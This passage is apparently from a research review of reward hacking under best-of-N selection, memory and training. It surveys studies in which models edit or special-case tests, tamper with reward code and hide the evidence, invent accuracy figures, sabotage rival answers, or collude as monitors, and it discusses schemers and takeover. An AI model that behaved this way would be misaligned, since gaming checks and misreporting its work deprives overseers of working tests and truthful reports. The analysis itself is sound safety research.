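Much of the record's effect on the model came from the attempts themselves. Without a record, 16.3% of the model's new programs matched one of ten earlier attempts. When the model was shown those attempts, 34.3% did. The share was still about 27% when all ten were marked as failures, and about 30% when the model was told not to imitate them.

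The table gives the share of new programs that reproduced one particular attempt.

| What the prompt contained | Lowest-scoring attempt | Highest-scoring attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The true rewards shifted both figures slightly in the direction that reinforcement learning would. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect.

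The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues' instructions refer to the responses with the highest reward, which is meaningless when every reward is zero. Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models, and they note that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested. Their results still suggest that if a model imitates whatever it is shown, keeping an exploit in the prompt may make it more common, even with a low score attached. The rule for choosing which attempts go into the prompt may then matter more than their scores.

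### Tests with the wrong answers

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the feedback is wrong. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests so that no correct program could pass both. After each attempt, the system showed the model one failing test, whether or not its expected output was correct, and the model could revise its program up to eight times. The researchers used hidden tests with correct outputs to measure whether the programs actually worked.

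All six models got worse as they revised, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For most of them, the largest drop came at the first revision, when they abandoned working programs to satisfy an incorrect test. GPT-5 tended to recover once it saw a correct test. Claude's results kept falling, although they kept improving on the same kind of problems when the tests were correct.

The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the faulty revisions into types. Its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, between 40% and 70% of the faults were what they call semantic drift, in which the program starts to solve a different problem from the one stated. Writing the false answer directly into the code was fairly rare in most models.

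None of the models could edit the tests, so they couldn't alter the scorer. Chen and colleagues count all these revisions as in-context reward hacking. A program that passes a false test exploits an error in the visible tests, but we can infer little from the label about why the model wrote it.

Further training could strengthen or weaken the habit. Reinforcement learning on ordinary coding feedback raised one eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's faulty revisions from 229 to 855, and adding false tests to the training data brought them down to 85. Over eight revisions with false tests, the model trained on such tests went from solving 47.7% of problems to 50.5%. It did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, where a model that has learned to distrust feedback will sometimes ignore good advice.

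### Obeying the feedback or seeking the score

A programmer who gets a failing test from a client might reasonably conclude that they misread the specification. The models in the false-test experiment may have done the same. They received a failing test and a request to improve the program, but never their pass rate. Semantic drift fits this explanation well, since the revised programs often follow a reading of the problem under which the false test would be correct.

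Gallego's experiments face a similar objection. He gave models a writing task and a style guide. Hidden in the guide was code that would give the maximum score to any text containing a certain irrelevant word. On average, 59% of the responses used the word. The models never received a score, so they were responding to a description of the scorer. Using the word exploits the hidden rule, but it also complies with the guide.

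Gallego also told the models not to game the reward. The average share of responses containing the word fell to about 42%, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 67% to 35%, and GPT-4.5 only from 67% to 62%. If the models had simply obeyed, the drop should have been larger, unless they didn't regard including the word as gaming. When he had the models criticize their first response and then rewrite the guide, they usually deleted the planted rule, and only 3.2% of the new responses contained the word.

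To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to make the instruction and the score disagree. Suppose one test in the calendar example expects the wrong weekday for 29 February. The user tells the model either to satisfy that test or to ignore it. Independently of that instruction, the returned score either counts the test or leaves it out, and the model learns which.

| | Score counts the false test | Score leaves it out |
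|---|---|---|
| User says to satisfy it | Either motive predicts a wrong patch | Only obedience predicts a wrong patch |
| User says to ignore it | Only score-seeking predicts a wrong patch | Neither predicts a wrong patch |

The earlier attempts in the prompt should be identical in all four conditions, as in Kwon and colleagues' second experiment. Otherwise, the model might only be copying a wrong patch it has seen. The informative condition is the one in which the user says to ignore the test but the score still counts it. A wrong patch in that condition would be good evidence that the model follows scores over instructions, though the model might also be treating the score as the better guide to what the user wants.

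The checklist experiment comes closest to this condition. The user asked for a truthful report, but a false one earned a higher reward, and many rollouts ended with the false one. However, the system had also told the model to reflect on its low reward and improve, which is an instruction to raise the score. A useful control would keep the reflection and retries but return random rewards. If false claims were just as common, pressure to change a rejected answer would explain them better than the model pursuing reward.

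### Memory as a carrier of feedback

In all these experiments, the feedback disappears when the task ends. Other systems store past attempts with their results, or short lessons drawn from them, and add the relevant ones to the prompt for later tasks. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading explanation in a single refinement loop may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers.

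Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompt. One revision raised the rate at which a judge model approved the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but it was no more precise at finding defects. The new wording exploited the judge's preference and arguably led it to overrate the reasoning. That wording then stayed in the prompt for every later request.

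Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt contained a history of earlier actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one case, reassuring replies had received better feedback, and a medical assistant advised a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models chose the action with the best feedback record, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so most often and GPT-5 least often.

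These choices exploit the gap between past ratings and what people need. But the researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the figure measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often a working system would produce such a record. They report similar results from simulated conversations where the record built up by itself. *MemEvoBench (2026)* extends such tests to seven domains and 36 types of risk, with memories that mix correct and misleading content.

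Memory can also change behaviour that the scores didn't measure. Shao and colleagues let an agent built on a large Qwen coding model collect strategies over three rounds of software problems. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

Combined with selection, memory can turn a rare exploit into a common one. In the earlier example, the model writes an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and it outscores everything else, so best-of-10 returns it on about 1% of requests. Now suppose the system stores each winning answer and adds it to the end of the prompt when the same request recurs. If the model reproduces a stored exploit in 13.2% of its answers, the figure for the best attempt in Kwon and colleagues' test, ten candidates will include it about 76% of the time. The system has then learned the exploit without any change to the model's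 weights. An operator can undo this by deleting the entry, which is much easier than removing a learned behavior from the weights. Finding the entry is harder than deleting it, because people can read a stored instruction and still fail to predict its effects, as Wahi points out.

Memory also restores some of the conditions that Cohen's argument needs and plain best-of-N lacks. In the example of 1,000 requests, a record of past scores would show that they rose from 0.9 to 1.0 after answer B changed the scorer, and that they fell back if the operator repaired it. A model whose goal was high scores could learn from this record that changing the scorer raised its scores and that repairs lowered them. A model without that goal might still repeat B because the record marks it as a success, just as the models in Shao and colleagues' cases repeated actions with good ratings. None of the memory experiments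 let a model change its scorer, so whether a frozen model would use a record this way is untested.

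## Models that learned in training to seek a high score

Training may teach a model to seek high scores, because a model that seeks them will get them on many kinds of task. Plain best-of-N can't teach this to a frozen model, but a model that had learned it in training would seek high scores on every later request, including those where a selector chooses among its answers.

### Motives that look alike in training

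*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, addresses the question using a framework called the behavioral selection model. The framework treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning habits, goals or anything else inside it that drives behaviour. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. The framework is used to assess how far each pattern's own actions would cause it to survive training and influence what the AI does in deployment.

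Three families of pattern would do well. Fitness-seekers want that influence itself or something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want a more distant goal, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means to it. Kludges are bundles of narrower habits that together earn high reward, such as special-casing tests and flattering the user.

In training, a reward-seeker, a kludge and a schemer might all submit the calendar patch that checks for three leap days. They could behave differently if an operator announced that the tests now used a hundred random dates. A reward-seeker would write a thorough fix, because nothing else would pass. A kludge might keep special-casing dates because it learned to in training. A schemer would write whatever kept it in use.

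Redwood Research considers fitness-seeking plausible because it is one simple goal that works across all of training. Scheming is similarly general, but it requires an extra step of reasoning about why influence is useful. A model can earn high reward without that step, so training might remove it and leave a fitness-seeker. Redwood also considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. One reason is that developers can use inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may exploit the scorer. A model that intends to follow instructions can then earn high reward without learning to disobey.

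Selection of this kind continues after training. A company decides which models to deploy and can withdraw one that misbehaves, so a pattern that avoids notice may outlast one that openly pursues reward. Redwood Research calls a pattern that aims to survive selection an influence-seeker. Redwood also expects motives to drift during deployment as models reflect on them, and to spread between copies of a model through memory banks, shared context or further training.

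### Seeking reward when nothing updates

It's unclear what a reward-seeker would do after training ends, and Redwood Research also considers the question ambiguous. The model might always act as if it were still in training. Such a model would have received more reward in training than one that stopped trying for a high score whenever it mistook training for deployment. But training penalizes a lack of effort only in situations that occur during training. If real deployment looks more like deployment than anything the model saw in training, then training put little pressure on the model to keep trying there.

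Scoring outputs at inference time removes some of this ambiguity. Redwood Research counts a model as a reward-seeker if it seeks "the score the reward-model would assign", whether or not that score changes any weights. Best-of-N still produces such a score on every request, so for a model with this goal, reward does not end with training.

How far ahead such a model would plan depends on what it treats as one episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, a model that treats each request as an episode prefers answer A, which scores higher now, while a model that treats the whole deployment as one episode prefers answer B, which raises every later score. Redwood Research considers a takeover a much more plausible strategy in the second case, because a short episode rarely contains enough actions to carry one out.

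A model could also learn to seek a higher score than other answers to the same prompt. Training could encourage this through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that judges each answer by comparing its reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. If one attempt sabotaged the others, training would reinforce the sabotage. Best-of-N also compares answers to the same prompt, so a model with this motive would have a reason to sabotage the others there too. If all eight calendar patches shared a workspace, a patch that broke the program for the other seven would be selected. Giving each patch a fresh copy of the project prevents this.

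The scorer may be a copy of the model whose answers it scores, and it might favour those answers for that reason. Redwood Research discusses a close parallel, in which a model monitors another instance of itself for misbehaviour. A monitor that seeks only its own reward gains nothing by hiding the other instance's misbehaviour, and it risks a low reward if someone checks. This protection fails for attacks too subtle for developers to recognize, because the monitor wouldn't expect a reward for reporting them. A monitor that seeks influence has a different reason not to report misbehaviour, since exposing the other instance might lead the company to withdraw them both.

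### Scoring well as a means to something else

A model can pursue high scores without valuing them for their own sake. In best-of-N, people use only the candidate with the highest score, so a model with a goal that depends on its answer being used has a reason to seek that score.

The judge model grades a calendar patch higher if a comment claims that the maintainers approved it. A model whose goal is a correct fix can make its correct patch more likely to be selected by adding this false comment. A model whose goal is to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the program, has the same reason to add the comment to a patch containing the backdoor.

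This reasoning requires several things of the model:

1. It knows or suspects that a selector will compare its answer with others and discard the losers.
2. It can predict what will raise the score.
3. It wants something that depends on which answer people use.
4. An answer that wins can still bring about what it wants.
5. It can work this out while writing, or it learned the behaviour in training, because the selector gives it no feedback.

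The strength of the motive can be written down. Let p be the chance that the model's candidate wins, v its value to the model if it does, and w the value the model expects if another candidate wins. The expected value is

p × v + (1 − p) × w = w + p × (v − w)

A higher chance of winning helps only in proportion to v − w, the difference in value between this candidate and the likely alternative. Suppose the model's goal is a correct fix, and its candidate is correct but has only a one-in-eight chance of winning. If the alternative would be correct half the time, guaranteeing a win raises the chance of a correct fix from 56% to 100%. If the alternative would be correct 95% of the time, guaranteeing a win adds only about four percentage points.

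In plain best-of-N, the candidates come from the same model with the same prompt, so they often serve the same aim, and the model has less reason to make one beat the others. If the model decides to add the false comment to one candidate, the others will probably contain it too, and the ranking will stay the same. The comment helps only if the model adds it selectively, for instance to the patches it believes are correct.

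A model with a consistent aim may not need to influence the scorer, because selection can filter out a fault only if some candidates lack it. Suppose the judge reliably ranks patches with a backdoor last. The system then returns a patch with a backdoor only if all eight candidates contain one. This happens 43% of the time if the model writes the backdoor in 90% of its patches, and 92% of the time if it does so in 99% of them.

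The same point applies to a model that seeks lasting control of the scorer. To get answer B chosen when answer A scores higher, the model would have to raise B's current score above A's or make every candidate B. Selection based only on current scores therefore obstructs such a model as long as some candidates are honest.

### Tampering that training made more likely

Evidence that training can produce behaviour directed at a scorer goes back at least to Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat, beginning with agreeing with the user's political views. Later tasks allowed more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.

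At the end, the researchers gave the model a task it had not been trained on, with a copy of its own reward code that it could edit. It tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the evidence in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful, without the series of cheating tasks, made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials.

Zero attempts in 100,000 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. The trained model's rate was about 45 times that. Both rates are low, but selection would widen the absolute difference between them. If a system drew 1,000 candidates and the selector used the altered scores, so that tampering always won, it would return a case of tampering about 75% of the time with the trained model and at most 3% of the time with the model that made no attempts.

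Training the model to be harmless didn't significantly change the rate of tampering. Training away its sycophancy reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero. However, the researchers built the tasks to reward dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic made no claim about how often models in use at the time would tamper with rewards in realistic settings.

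### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested commercial and open models without further training. They took problems from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected output, for instance requiring f(2) to equal 5 when the specification implied 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added the false one, so no ordinary function could pass both. A program could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures cheating.

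The models could read and edit the tests, though their instructions prohibited changing them. They had up to ten submissions and could see which tests had failed. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the problems in the one-off version and 54% in the conflicting version. On the one-off version of LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter, self-contained problems, it cheated on 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests, which alters the scorer. Others wrote special cases for the test inputs, or made a function count its own calls so that it could return 4 the first time and 5 the second. A subtler method was to return an object that tests as equal to anything, a trick much like that of the AlphaEvolve program that redefined the length of a list. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

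The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt, but only 1% of the time under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 could evidently recognize the conflict, and it had probably taken the looser prompt to mean that its task was to pass the tests. The strict prompt reduced o3's cheating less, from over 85% to 33%.

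The next table shows the conflicting SWE-bench problems, where cheating remained common even with the strict prompt. In the last row, Zhong and colleagues also let the model end the task by asking for human help.

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 66% | Not reported | 55% |
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict prompt with a way to stop | 9% | 12% | Much smaller effect |

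This comes close to the condition that best separates obedience from score-seeking, in which the user says to ignore a false test but the score still counts it. The rates of around 50% under a strict prompt suggest that these models often put passing the tests above following the instruction. But giving GPT-5 and o3 a way to stop had a large effect, which points to another explanation for their behavior. The system had required them to keep submitting, and much of their cheating may have come from having no acceptable way to give up. A model determined to get the highest score would have had little reason to ask for help, since that didn't pass the tests.

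Allowing several submissions with repeated feedback had a smaller effect, raising the average cheating rate on the conflicting problems from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the models worse at the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but special-casing and false equality were still possible.

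Zhong and colleagues' results suggest how best-of-N would behave when the tests are incorrect, though they didn't try it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing an incorrect test, at least one of eight attempts will pass 7.7% of the time. If the chance is 33%, at least one will pass up to 96% of the time, but less often if the model always cheats on some problems and never on others. Whenever an attempt passes, the selector would return a cheating program, because no honest program can pass.

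### Does reinforcement learning raise exploit rates?

The models in *ImpossibleBench* had no honest way to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks that could be solved honestly, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a log. The system prompt didn't mention evaluation or oversight. A grader outside the model's environment recomputed the answers, and a separate rule-based check searched the record of commands and files for exploits.

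Thaman tested whether reinforcement learning makes exploits more common. The best comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training data. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of task.

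Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Comparisons within other companies show the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, against 11.8% for o3, which relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks, although Thaman says their training also included reinforcement learning. What developers reward and what else they train for presumably matter as much as whether they use reinforcement learning.

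Some of the smaller numbers are hard to interpret. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on data tasks, but describes ten instances of that task family with six steps each, and one exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. This discrepancy can't easily explain the large gap between the DeepSeek models, but small differences between other models deserve little weight.

Harder tasks also led to more exploits. When Thaman increased the honest work required but left the same shortcuts available, the exploit rate rose for every model. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chains of tasks, the rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first with a hidden check that the model couldn't run itself. Measures such as protecting the evaluation files and checking outputs more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed how many tasks the models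 completed.

In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked its submission and inferred that the script never opened the trained model file. It then submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by calling the shortcut practical or efficient.

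These explanations fit a motive that Redwood Research lists separately from ordinary reward-seeking. A model with this motive thinks of itself as a helpful assistant, but training has led it to believe that users want whatever earns reward. It would behave much like a reward-seeker, though explaining that the user wants something else might correct it. We would expect GPT-5's response to the strict prompt on LiveCodeBench if the model had this motive, but also if it had only a kludge of habits that respond to instructions.

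A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly driven to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these runs as evaluations, which would not normally update weights, but reports that earlier reinforcement learning had reinforced similar cheating in the model most responsible. The agents' behavior therefore fits a disposition carried over from training better than one that arose from selection.

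The three experiments show that frozen models sometimes work toward a test or grader, and that training and instructions affect how often they do. But no model was told that a selector would choose among its answers. The three prompts proposed earlier for the calendar task would measure how a model responds to selection itself, because two of them differ only in whether the score decides which patch the system returns.

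### Looking for the motive

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to reveal reward-seekers. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects developers to withdraw it afterward, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker should refuse so that its aims stay hidden.

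The model has to believe the offer, though, and it might suspect that developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If they do, the next version may learn to distrust such offers. Redwood Research warns more generally that training against every visible sign of misalignment can leave the motives that are hardest to detect.

Inference-time selection can hide evidence in a similar way. Suppose a model cheats openly in one out of ten answers, and the scorer always ranks those answers last. Developers who read only the top-ranked of eight answers to each request will see cheating about once in 100 million requests. To learn what the model is disposed to do, they also have to read the discarded answers.

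### Training a model for its selector

Developers can also include selection in training. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* that ordinary training optimizes the quality of a single answer, even if the finished system will draw 32 and keep one. Their method draws N answers during training, uses the verifier to choose one, and changes the weights to raise the true reward of the chosen answer.

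This changes what a model has reason to learn. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, the verifier never makes a mistake, and the model gets a problem wrong with probability p. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability

1 − p^N

With 32 candidates, raising the model's success rate on a hard problem from 3% to 4% raises the system's success rate from 62% to 73%. On a problem the model solves half the time, the same one-point improvement adds less than a billionth to the system's success rate. Training for best-of-N therefore concentrates on hard problems, and on easier ones the model can use some candidates to try unusual approaches with little effect on the system's success rate.

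With a learned verifier, this training raised a two-billion-parameter Gemma model's best-of-32 accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 26.8% to 30.8%, and its single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%. A version that used the true reward to select during training raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, from 60% to 67%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

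The choice of reward explains much of the difference. Under the new method, a wrong answer earns nothing even if the verifier scores it highly, so training makes such answers less common. If developers used the verifier's score as the final reward, training would reinforce them. Even when the reward depends on correctness, the model may learn to present correct answers in ways that raise the verifier's score, because a correct answer gets credit only if the verifier selects it.

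Chow and colleagues also found that it was critical to train with the same verifier that would later select outputs. Models trained with the true reward as the selector improved less when the learned verifier replaced it. The weights had apparently adapted to a particular scorer, but such a model needn't represent the scorer and may only have acquired tendencies that suit it.

Selection can also affect a model's weights less directly, when developers fine-tune the model on its own selected answers, as Llama 2's developers did. Chow and colleagues describe two such methods, STaR and ReST-EM, which repeat the process over several rounds. An operator does much the same thing by logging a deployed system's selected answers and training the next version on them.

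This process could favour a general tendency to look for flaws in the scorer over a fixed exploit. Suppose each initially produces one answer in a million, the system uses best-of-10, and the scorer's flaws vary, so the fixed exploit works on only a tenth of tasks. Answers from the general tendency are selected whenever they appear, so their share grows about tenfold per round. The fixed exploit's share grows about tenfold on a tenth of tasks and stays the same on the rest, which is about 1.9-fold growth overall. After three rounds, the general tendency produces about one answer in 1,000 and the fixed exploit about one in 146,000.

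The calculation assumes that training on an answer strengthens the tendency that produced it, but the training might only teach the model to copy that particular answer. The calculation also depends on how the training answers are filtered. STaR trains only on correct answers, so if its correctness check is sound, it doesn't strengthen a tendency that only fools a learned scorer.
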